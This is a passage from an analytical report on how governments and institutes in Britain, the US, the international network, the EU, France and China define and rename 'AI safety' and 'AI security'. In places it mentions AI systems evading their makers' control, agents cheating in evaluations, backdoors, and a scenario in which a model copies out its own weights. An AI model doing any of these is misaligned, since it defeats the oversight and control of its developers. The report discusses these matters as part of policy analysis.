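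The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. The developers' own results show the same trend. Google DeepMind acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon model was harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

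This research is safety work in the ordinary sense, because it protects against harm that no person intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes first among the things that monitoring can detect, ahead of unauthorised actions. Even a deliberate act by an agent is a security matter only for people who count the AI system as an adversary, as in the earlier example of the deleted files. Still, the methods draw heavily on security, and the institute's agenda includes research on which defences against human attackers would also work against AI agents.

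### Effects on society

After the renaming, the institute cut its work on bias, as critics had expected, but kept most of its other work on social harm. Its research on human influence includes experiments on how AI persuades people, deceives them or leads them to become emotionally attached. In one experiment, a player acting as a detective chats with a second player and tries to guess that player's gender. The second player is told either to be honest or to deceive. A chatbot can take either part, so the researchers can measure how well it reads people and how well it misleads them.

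The agenda describes research on societal resilience as new for 2025. It covers excessive reliance on AI, job losses, unreliable outputs that endanger health, markets destabilized by many interacting AI agents, and infrastructure with AI built into its core systems. This largely answers the complaint that the institute would deal only with harms that have a clear perpetrator, since it could now study a water company's faulty AI system even if no criminal had tampered with it.

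The institute has also published research that most people would not call security work. This includes a large study of how chatbots persuade, which appeared in *Science* in December 2025, and research on whether chatbots inform or mislead voters. In February 2026 the institute published a pilot study, done with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises workers' productivity. It also found that a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support, which the Guardian made the headline of its coverage in December 2025.

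Bias is the clear exception, because the agenda contains no plan to test whether models discriminate. The deception experiment is relevant to unequal effects, since it may show that some groups of people are easier to fool than others.

### A broader mandate or a narrower one

The OECD's policy database describes the new mandate as broader and lists AI-enabled cyber threats and hostile uses of AI as additions, but both were already in the first group of evaluations planned in 2023. *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), by the technology trade body techUK, describes the change more cautiously as a stronger focus on security risks.

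The record supports the critics who called the new mandate narrower. Ministers removed bias and freedom of speech from it, and the subjects the institute has since added already fell within the very broad definition of AI safety in its founding document. The institute does more work than before, though, and has dedicated researchers on more subjects, probably because it has several times as many technical staff and much more capable models to test. It also still uses the language of safety, and its home page describes its goal as advanced AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial".

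### What ministers told Parliament in June 2026

On 16 June 2026 the House of Lords debated the implications of AI for national security. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. The minister also said the institute was "looking closely at the question of alignment", and that the government particularly supported this work.

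One member said that the institute had found ways around the models' safeguards before the launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had launched them anyway. The member asked for a law letting the institute delay or prevent such a launch. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested the models but did not comment on the reported weaknesses. The minister said that advice to companies had followed and that regulators in each sector were best placed to manage the risks.

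The institute had therefore gained no new powers with its new name. In October 2026 it began a larger effort on technical practices that might later become formal standards, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) ruled out trying to impose requirements on developers.

### What a comparison of documents cannot show

The minister also told the Lords that the institute publishes its findings so that others can address the risks. The institute publishes a great deal, but it acknowledges in its agenda that it cannot disclose the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. The undisclosed part is probably weighted towards weapons and national security. The published record may therefore overstate the share of the work that is social research, and could hide the shift towards national security that Narayan described.

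Besides its protective purpose, secrecy helps keep test results reliable. If test questions reach a model's training data, the model may score well because it was trained on the answers. In an essay described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute gives both reasons for withholding sensitive details. An outsider cannot tell which reason applies to a particular omission.

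The documents also give little indication of how much effort went into each subject. The staff figures are not broken down by subject, and the headings in a research agenda do not show how many people work under them. The comparison also cannot establish what the renaming caused. Models improved so much between 2023 and 2026 that an institute still called "Safety" might well have expanded its research on cyberattacks and alignment too. The removal of bias as a research subject is easier to trace to a decision by ministers, because they announced it with the new name.

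## The US centre's two changes of name

Britain has changed one word of its institute's name, but the United States has renamed its counterpart twice. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops voluntary technical standards. On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). After a presidential order of 29 September 2026, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

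Each change added one letter to the original abbreviation, AISI, and gave some of the old letters new meanings. From 2025, the "S" stood for "standards" instead of "safety". In the latest version, "AI" stands for "Advancing Innovation".

### From safety to standards

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the first change in a press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025). The release calls the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" and uses the word "safety" only when giving the institute's old name. Lutnick complained that censorship and regulations had long operated "under the guise of national security" and said such standards would no longer limit innovators. In his next sentence, he promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards".

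Oddly, Lutnick blamed the term he was keeping rather than "safety", the one he was dropping. Vance had been suspicious of "safety" in Paris that February. The release gives no example of the censorship, and the old institute could not regulate anyone. Companies shared details of their models with it voluntarily, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

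The centre's new name contains neither "safety" nor "security", but its duties involve security in more than one sense. It is to develop guidelines that improve the security of AI systems, meaning their protection from attackers, which is the older sense of "AI security". It is also to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, mostly through misuse. And it is to examine AI systems made by America's adversaries for backdoors (hidden means of access or control) and other "covert, malicious behavior", where the suspected attacker is the system's own developer or a government behind it.

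Other duties are commercial or diplomatic. The centre is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It compares American and foreign systems, and represents the country abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. It is also supposed to ensure American dominance of international AI standards, with NIST's help.

A month after the announcement, Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion piece that the new name marked a change of national priorities, from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to putting innovation, speed and global competitiveness first. The duties listed in the release clearly support his point about competitiveness. They are weaker evidence on accountability, which is better judged by what the centre did in 2026.

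### What counts as a demonstrable risk

The release tells the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", but does not define "demonstrable". The word most naturally means a risk that somebody can show in a test today, rather than one based on a forecast. An evaluator can ask a model for help with a chemical weapon and have a chemist check the answer, but nobody can run a comparable test of what a much more capable system will do in five years.

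All three examples belong to security under the intent test, because the main worry in each is a person who wants to do harm. The list includes neither loss of control nor ordinary accidents, like a chatbot giving the wrong dose. The words "such as" leave room for both, as they did in the British press release, but Kyle's Munich speech, unlike Lutnick's statement, named loss of control.

Which risks count as demonstrable can change, however. In June 2025 an official could have dismissed loss of control as speculative. In September 2026, after alarming reports of systems evading their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration has not said how it will check that they comply. By November the Associated Press was writing of mounting reports of out-of-control AI agents.

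If an incident has already happened, the risk of another is demonstrable in any ordinary sense, so the centre could test for loss of control under its existing duties. It has already done some related work, including a post on its research blog about cheating in evaluations of AI agents, a problem that comes from the systems' own behaviour rather than from criminals.

### The "super intelligence" order

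The second change of name began with President Trump's objection to the word "artificial" and had little to do with the centre. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that the word made the technology sound fake, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. About a week after the speech, he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

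The order requires federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". It covers letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory materials, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey, a lawyer, calls the immediate change "linguistic" and warns that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies, because federal agencies will write "SI" while state laws, contracts and company policies keep using "AI".

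For now, the order defines "super intelligence" using a federal statute's definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. Under this definition, a spam filter counts as super intelligence.

Most people who already used the term meant something far more powerful. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that the industry typically uses it for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adopted the president's term but not his definition when it renamed its AI policy programme "Super Intelligence Policy" in November. Hammond, in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, reserves the term for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts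 in several respects. He gives spam filters as an example of something that counts as "artificial intelligence" but not as "super intelligence".

The difference could matter in law. In the week of Giella's article, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, by which he presumably meant machines that outthink people. If the statute used the order's definition, the ban would also cover spam filters.

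The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a statutory definition, say whether it should change the existing one for AI, and recommend any further action by the president. The deadline was 28 November, and it is not publicly clear whether Kratsios met it. On 6 December, Giella still gave the borrowed definition as the order's meaning and reported that people were still confused about the term.

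Kratsios set out some of his thinking before the order, in a speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He described American work on testing models and argued against new international bodies that might constrain innovation. Wiley expects these points to shape the proposal, but they concern policy and offer little help in deciding where to draw the line between a spam filter and a machine that outperforms scientists.

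### How agencies have complied

NIST revised *Super intelligence*, a topic page that dates from 2017, on 30 September 2026, the day after Trump signed the order. The National Science Foundation's *Super Intelligence* now describes the agency as a major federal funder of "SI research".

The White House has also applied the term to earlier policies. Its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes the Genesis Mission, a science programme from November 2025, as an "SI-for-Science" initiative, and lists a July 2025 order on technology exports under the heading "The American SI Stack". The orders can keep their original wording, so a reader who searches for "SI" may not find an order from 2025.

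Giella found that officials mostly complied, with lapses in some of the largest departments. On a web page about a supply-chain agreement, the State Department calls the agreement its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced research awards to advance Super Intelligence, but half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names, including AXIS, short for "AI-extended Interfacial Separations".

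The order has met open resistance outside the executive branch. Governor Gavin Newsom told California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier model that had reached or nearly reached that level. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy".

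According to the order, the term reflects the technology's "limitless opportunities", and the stated reason for choosing it does not include danger. Trump came closer to mentioning danger on 4 December, when he said the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be a little careful with it.

### The same duties under a new name

The Commerce Department listed six duties for the centre in June 2025. The centre's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six in the same order.

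| Duty | June 2025 | Current NIST page |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and voluntary standards | Security of AI systems, with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and others | Security of SI systems, with NIST staff |
| Agreements with developers, and evaluations of risks to national security | AI capabilities, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | SI capabilities, with the same focus |
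| Comparison with other countries | American and adversary AI systems | American and adversary SI systems |
| Vulnerabilities and foreign influence | Backdoors and covert behaviour in adversaries' AI systems | The same, in adversaries' SI systems |
| Work with other agencies | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies | Unchanged |
| Representation abroad | Against burdensome foreign regulation and for American dominance of AI standards | The same, for SI standards |

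Apart from "SI", the only substantive difference is that the current page no longer names the Information Technology Laboratory, and that edit may be older than the new name. The page still uses "Department of Defense", although Trump had ordered a new name for that department too. Whoever updated the list seems only to have replaced "AI" with "SI". Since the order defines SI as whatever the law calls AI, the replacement did not change the meaning of any duty.

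A new name is therefore poor evidence of a new mandate. In 2025 the government announced a new name and a set of duties together, so Carvao could reasonably treat the name as a sign of wider change. In 2026 it changed the name again but kept the duties. A foreign official who saw only the two announcements might well have judged the second more important, because "super intelligence" sounds much more dramatic than "standards and innovation".

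News agencies have continued to associate the centre with safety since the government removed the word from its name. An Associated Press headline in November 2026 called it the US center for AI safety, 17 months after the change. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described it as evaluating models "for safety and capabilities". The people reporting on the centre evidently regard this as safety work.

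### Agreements, money and missing reports

In May 2026, between the centre's two changes of name, the consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that works with it also dropped "safety" from its title, 11 months after the centre had done so.

The centre made voluntary testing agreements with developers in 2026, as its duties provide. On 2 June, Trump created a larger testing system, also voluntary for developers, with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order lets the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to 30 days before their public release. Trump had declined to sign an order on the subject on 21 May, and the final text gave the government less time than some in the industry had expected, according to Fortune (2026). Reuters reports that the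 centre has a part in testing under the order, although its name, unlike the order's title, does not include the word "security".

The centre has few resources for the job. It receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Its leadership has also been unstable. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since served as acting director.

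In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems. The newest item on NIST's page assesses GLM-5.2, a model released by the Chinese company Z.ai on 16 June 2026, which is consistent with a halt in the summer. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. The halt might be explained by staff departures, or by a decision to keep sensitive findings private or to spare companies embarrassment.

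The centre's published duties would not settle the argument, because none of the six requires it to publish anything. The second describes its evaluations as "unclassified", which means only that they contain no official secrets. An agency can withhold an unclassified report indefinitely. Kyle also withheld some British test results, but he announced this in advance and said that the allies would see them. The American halt is harder to assess because nobody in government has explained it publicly.

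Carvao's remark about public accountability therefore looks stronger now than when he made it. But the name he was criticising did not directly cause the change, which came roughly a year after that name was adopted and after the centre had published assessments under it.

### Staff reporting to the White House

In October 2026 Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce Department official told the site that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

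All these sources were anonymous. The accounts differ on how formal the arrangement is, but they agree that authority has moved towards the White House. Officially, the centre remains where it was, and the 2025 press release said it would "continue to operate within NIST".

A White House official told The Information that the administration's reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. This is plausible, because a warning that takes a week to pass through a department loses much of its value if the government has at most 30 days to examine a model before its release. Some supporters also think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

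Critics fear that the White House will politicise decisions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that it could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. The AP report compares AI testing with crash tests, in which government researchers drive cars into walls, publish the data and set national safety standards. The centre has no power to set binding standards, so publication was one of the few ways its results could put pressure on a company.

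The nuclear conventions keep regulators independent of the bodies promoting nuclear energy. The centre is not a regulator, but the same reasoning applies to it, because people will doubt a favourable test result from an office whose superiors want the technology to succeed. The White House says on its website on the subject that America is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win it. Lutnick had asked the centre to "enhance U.S. innovation" from the start, so it was never very separate from the promoters, and the new reporting lines reduce that separation further.

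In early October, Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton will coordinate the government's wider efforts to keep the country's lead in AI. His appointment is a stronger sign of a security approach than the centre's name, although an intelligence director might not have much to say about accidents.

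### The House bill

A bill in the House of Representatives would establish the centre in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The abbreviation would go back to CAISI, with the "S" now standing for "security". The House science committee voted unanimously to advance the bill on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill, which has support from both parties.

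The executive branch has renamed the centre twice without a vote in Congress, and a statute naming the centre would make a third such change harder. The statute would also keep "AI" in the centre's legal name, because the "super intelligence" order does not change statutes.

Members disagreed about money more than about the name. The bill would authorise up to $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress provided for 2026, though Congress must still vote the funds. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" for the centre's many responsibilities and proposed $100 million. He also proposed removing a limit on how many leading technical experts the centre could hire. He withdrew both amendments, saying that nobody yet knew the right figures. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, supported more than $20 million but did not want the amount to endanger the bill.

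In late June the bill still needed a vote of the full House, and Obernolte expected to know more about the cost by the time it was ready for one. He was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would write the centre into law, override many state laws on AI and add provisions on the safety of frontier models.

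## The international network, the EU and languages with one word for both

Britain and the United States could each rename their own institute, but the international network they both belonged to needed a name that ten members could accept. The network began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The trade news service MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

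### From safety to measurement

In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out to advance AI safety, explain the risks of advanced AI to governments and the public, and suggest ways to reduce harm. The UK Government press release announcing the new name, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, gives a narrower aim, to ensure that the science of measuring AI keeps pace with the technology.

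| | Mission statement, November 2024 | Announcement, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The word "safety" | 15 times, not counting the title | Only in the network's old name |
| Risk and harm | Among the main subjects | Neither word appears |
| Priorities | Research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries | Measurement and evaluation |
| Expected benefits | Wellbeing, peace and prosperity | Public trust, and through it adoption, jobs and business opportunities |

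The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change. Press releases are shorter and more promotional than mission statements, this one did not withdraw the earlier text, and testing was already one of the four priorities in 2024. The release attributes the new name to "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development, but does not say what was wrong with the old one.

The network's old name no longer described its members, since the British and American bodies had both dropped "safety" from their own names by June 2025. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources still used the old name when it reported on the members' meeting in Vancouver that summer.

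| Member | Body | "Safety" in the name? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Yes |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Yes |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Yes |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute (the name it received in 2024) | Yes |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute (the name it received in 2024) | Yes |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | No |
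| European Union | The European Commission's AI Office | No |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | No |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | No |

Kenya is the tenth member. The mission statement refers to "government mandated offices" as well as institutes, so a member did not need a body with "safety" in its name to join.

Canada's institute uses the abbreviation CAISI, as the US centre did from June 2025 until September 2026, so for more than a year the network had two members called CAISI, one named for safety and the other for standards. In July 2026, the Canadian institute's web page (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*) still used the network's old name. A month earlier, the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) had announced plans to expand the institute under its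 existing name.

Australia chose "safety" in late 2025, after Britain and the United States had dropped the word. Its AI Safety Institute works with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, so it is involved in security work despite its name. The government now also wants an AI safety regulator, according to the Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government* (2026). The regulator would enforce standards set in law on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country.

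### Why measurement is easier to agree on

Two governments can agree on how to test a model's hacking skill without agreeing on why to test it or what to do with the result. Canada might use the result to warn the public, while the United States might use it to compare American models with Chinese ones, but both need the test to be sound.

The members give different reasons for taking part. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US centre says it takes part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will advocate for American interests. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister, said in the December announcement that the network's mission was to make trust the foundation of progress. Australia's AI Safety Institute wants joint testing to help it manage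 risks before AI systems harm Australians. These aims would be hard to fit into a single definition of safety, especially with an American government that distrusted the word.

No member has publicly given this as the reason for the new name, but their behaviour since then fits the explanation quite well. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026. Most are standard laboratory practice. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, report their methods so that others can repeat it, and state how uncertain the results are.

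The network completed its first guide to best practice at a meeting in Seoul in July. According to AISI, the guide builds on a NIST publication and advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting the best performance out of a model. The other members could therefore base a common guide on American technical work without adopting American policy.

In one of the eight points, members agreed that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because a model's safeguards (in the AI sense) may work differently from one language to another. This matters for safety because a model might refuse a dangerous request in English and answer it in Korean. Australia has contributed to joint tests across languages, and to others that examined whether AI agents leak data or help with fraud.

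The new name also makes it easier for members to postpone deciding whether evaluations should use "risk models", which explain how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. The AI Security Institute lists this first among five matters on which members had not agreed. Some evaluators use risk models, while others measure performance on public benchmarks without linking the score to any danger. An organisation devoted to safety would have difficulty defending a test unconnected to harm, but the test can still be worthwhile for one devoted to measurement.

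The drawback of that flexibility is that members can agree on how to measure without agreeing on what to measure. A member that regards bias as a political subject can leave it out of its tests and still follow every recommendation about uncertainty and record-keeping. The network has also made little visible progress on inclusion. In July 2026 it still had only its ten original members, although it had hoped in 2024 to involve countries in all regions and at all levels of development.

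### Safety and security in the EU's Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses both words in the title of its "Safety and Security" chapter. Companies can sign the code voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter is for developers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Those who sign must write a framework explaining how they will assess and reduce that risk.

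METR, an American non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has written examples of what such a framework could look like. The one by METR (2025) that follows the final chapter has separate headings for "safety mitigations" and "security mitigations", meaning measures that reduce each kind of risk. An earlier one, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, follows the third draft of the Code. Its French version, METR's *Exemple de Cadre de Sécurité et de Sûreté (Projet)*, describes the two groups of measures in detail:

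- Safety measures change what the model does for its users. The developer removes dangerous material from the training data, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and monitors what goes in and comes out.
- Security measures keep the model from being stolen or tampered with. The developer encrypts its weights, limits which employees can reach them and guards against disloyal staff.

These examples illustrate how a company might comply, and the Code does not prescribe their wording. But they show that the chapter distinguishes the two words by what a company has to do under each, which is more useful to an engineer than abstract definitions.

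The Code counts a filter that stops a terrorist from getting weapon instructions out of a chatbot as a safety measure, even though the terrorist means harm, so it does not separate safety from security by intent. Its usage is much closer to the rival test described at the start, under which safety means protecting the surroundings from the system and security means protecting the system from its surroundings. Since the renaming, ministers in London have presented work on the same kind of threat as security. A company that operates in both the EU and the UK may therefore have to classify the same filter as safety in one and security in the other.

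METR's earlier example shows how a single danger can require both kinds of measure. Suppose a company expects its next model to give non-experts enough help to make a biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people. Before it develops the model, it must have security strong enough to prevent theft of the weights, because a thief could undo any training to refuse dangerous requests. Before it releases the model, it must train the model to refuse such requests, monitor use and check the identity of customers who want access to the advanced biological capabilities.

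Loss of control, one of the four risks in the example, links safety and security even more closely. In one scenario, listed under cyberattacks, a model finds weaknesses in the computers that host it and copies its own weights elsewhere. The barriers against theft would then also have to stop the model from getting its weights out.

This comes fairly near to surety. A signatory has one framework for both subjects, reports on both in the same document, and must decide who in the company is responsible for the risks. But there is no equivalent of use control. The Pentagon's surety instruction also requires people to weigh safety and security against each other, and putting two lists in one document does not by itself make anyone do that. For instance, METR's example includes independent external assessors, and each outsider with deep access to a model is another possible route for a leak. A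 company could satisfy its security staff by giving the assessors very little access, but that would weaken its safety case.

### Sûreté and sécurité

French also has two words, but they do not correspond directly to the English ones. In nuclear power, *sûreté nucléaire* means nuclear safety, though an English speaker going by the look of the words would probably get this wrong. The IAEA translates nuclear security as *sécurité nucléaire*.

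Since 2006, French law has defined *sécurité nucléaire* as a broad category that includes *sûreté*, protection from radiation, the prevention of malicious acts and emergency measures for the public after an accident. France therefore has a legal term in civil nuclear power that covers much of what the American "surety" covers, though not use control. "Surety" and *sûreté* come from the same Old French word, but translating "nuclear surety" as *sûreté nucléaire* would keep the prevention of accidents and leave out protection against theft.

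French aviation uses the two words the opposite way from the nuclear industry. *Sécurité* covers crashes and mechanical faults, and *sûreté* covers hijackers and bombs.

Writers on AI follow both conventions. *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, from the French think tank Institut Montaigne, called the British, American and Singaporean bodies "Instituts de Sûreté de l'IA", following nuclear usage. The French government chose *sécurité* for its own institute, INESIA, and the UK institute translates the word as "Security". But LNE (2025), a French testing laboratory that takes part in INESIA, described the institute's creation as France joining a network of "AI Safety Institutes". INESIA's leadership is also mixed, since the national secretariat for defence and security runs it with the directorate for enterprise.

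France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, avoids the problem by adding words. In its *Cybersécurité des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle*, *cybersécurité* applies only when there is an attacker, and *sûreté de fonctionnement* (roughly, dependable operation) covers other cases. ANSSI puts the English word "safety" in brackets after the French phrase to make its meaning clear. It counts wrong answers and poor performance as safety matters, whereas the US nuclear handbook distinguishes safety from reliability.

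ANSSI also gives examples in which a safety fault turns into a security problem. An AI system that writes firewall rules from ordinary-language requests might write one that is too lax. The mistake is unintended, so it begins as a failure of *sûreté*, but an attacker who finds the gap can use it to get into the network. The agency says it will deal with such faults only where they affect cybersecurity.

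Canada publishes in English and French, and the government's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) gives the institute two different English names. The headline uses "Safety Institute", but the text quotes the responsible minister praising the "Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security". The French version of his statement, which Brooks (2024) reproduces, uses *sécurité*, as does the institute's French name. Most likely somebody translated the quotation from French and picked the wrong English word. A reader who saw only the quotation could have concluded that Canada had founded a security institute three months before Britain renamed its own.

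Four months later, the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025) announced a "Safe and Secure" advisory group. In the French release from Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada, the group's AI is "sécuritaire et sûre". If the French words follow the English order, *sûre* means "secure" here, though it had meant "safe" in the minister's 2024 statement.

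METR used a language model to translate its framework into French and warns that the translation may contain errors. The title uses *sécurité* for safety and *sûreté* for security, as in French aviation. The summary, however, uses *sécurité* for both the training filters and the protection of the weights, so it loses the distinction on which the English text depends.

### One word in Chinese

The Center for AI Policy wrote in 2025 that English is one of the few languages that separate safety from security, and that Chinese, for example, does not. It gave no evidence for the general claim, which is true of everyday words in many languages but not of technical terms. German has *Sicherheit* for both, so a literal translation of the EU chapter's title would be "Sicherheit und Sicherheit", but German nuclear officials use *Sicherung* for protection against attackers. Spanish has *seguridad* for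 both, and the IAEA's Spanish texts add an adjective, "technological" for safety and "physical" for security.

The Chinese word *anquan* appears in the ordinary terms for food safety, cybersecurity and national security. Chinese can distinguish safety from security when necessary, and the IAEA's Chinese documents use *anquan* for nuclear safety and *anbao* for nuclear security. In AI, *anquan* normally means both. The British renaming is therefore hard to report in Chinese, since "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute" have the same natural translation.

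Chinese has one word for both safety and security, so translators have to choose between them in English. In September 2024, China's technical committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, issued a framework for governing the risks of AI, with an English version titled *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*. The translators used "safety" in the title and most of the headings, but "security" in the first principle. SESEC, a European standards project in China, circulated a copy with the same wording (*AI Safety Governance Framework*, 2025).

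| Where *anquan* appears | Published English | Also possible | How the other word could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Safety Governance Framework | AI Security Governance Framework | Readers might expect a plan against hackers and spies |
| First principle | "equal emphasis on development and security" | Equal emphasis on development and safety | Readers might take it as a promise to test products carefully |
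| Advice to the public | "Safety guidelines for general users" | Security guidelines for general users | Readers might expect advice on passwords and fraud |

The translators had good reason to switch words. The principle also calls for "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", a standard phrase in Chinese diplomacy, and "sustainable safety" would have hidden the reference. But the switch makes a single subject in Chinese look like two in English. A reader who knew only the title could take the framework for a Chinese counterpart of the early AI safety institutes, and one who knew only the principle could take it for a statement about national power.

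The second edition came out on 15 September 2025. The state-run newspaper China Daily uses both "safety" and "security" for the framework in English. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, calls it the "AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0", but the article links to another of the newspaper's reports, headlined "China releases security governance framework concerning AI".

### Agreements in two languages

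Suppose American and Chinese officials sign a statement promising to cooperate on "AI safety" in the English text and on AI *anquan* in the Chinese. The Americans may think they have agreed to share research on accidents and loss of control. The Chinese officials could fairly read the promise as also covering cyberattacks, or online content that their government considers a threat to national security. The vagueness may well help both sides to sign, but it becomes a problem later, when one side asks for information the other never meant to give.

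The same vagueness could also keep a negotiation from failing. If an American administration objected to "safety", its diplomats could ask for "security" in the English text, and the Chinese text could stay unchanged. An outside analyst who compared only the English drafts would mistakenly think the Chinese side had made a concession.

Negotiators can reduce the risk by describing events instead of relying on either word. A clause might require each government to warn the other within a day if an AI agent from one country breaks into computers in the other, or if a developer loses the ability to shut a system down. Such a clause would mean much the same in English, French and Chinese, and officials could tell whether the other side had kept it. Negotiators would still have to agree on what counts as breaking in, but that is a much narrower question than what *anquan* means.

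## Recent AI incidents sorted by the nuclear categories

Scholars have defined AI safety and AI security more strictly than the governments that use the terms in their institutes' names. This section applies the scholars' definitions, and the nuclear ones, to five cases from 2026. The definitions are easy to apply to criminals who attack with AI tools and to systems that make plain mistakes, but hard to apply to an AI agent that breaks into a government website while researching a harmless question.

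### How scholars define the two terms

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* applies the strictest version of the intent test. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid "unintended harmful outcomes" and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks. The paper illustrates the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a number calculated from the text, and Bob repeats the calculation to see whether anything has changed. This doesn't protect against an attacker, Eve, who can alter the message and calculate a matching checksum. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

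Safety and security need different tools because Eve, the adversary, adapts to a defence and noise does not. But the paper lists only human adversaries, such as hackers, criminal organisations and malicious insiders. It puts misaligned objectives under safety, next to software bugs, so an agent that works around a rule counts as noise. This is the weakest point of the definitions, because an agent that looks for a way around a barrier behaves more like Eve, and a defence designed for noise may not stop it.

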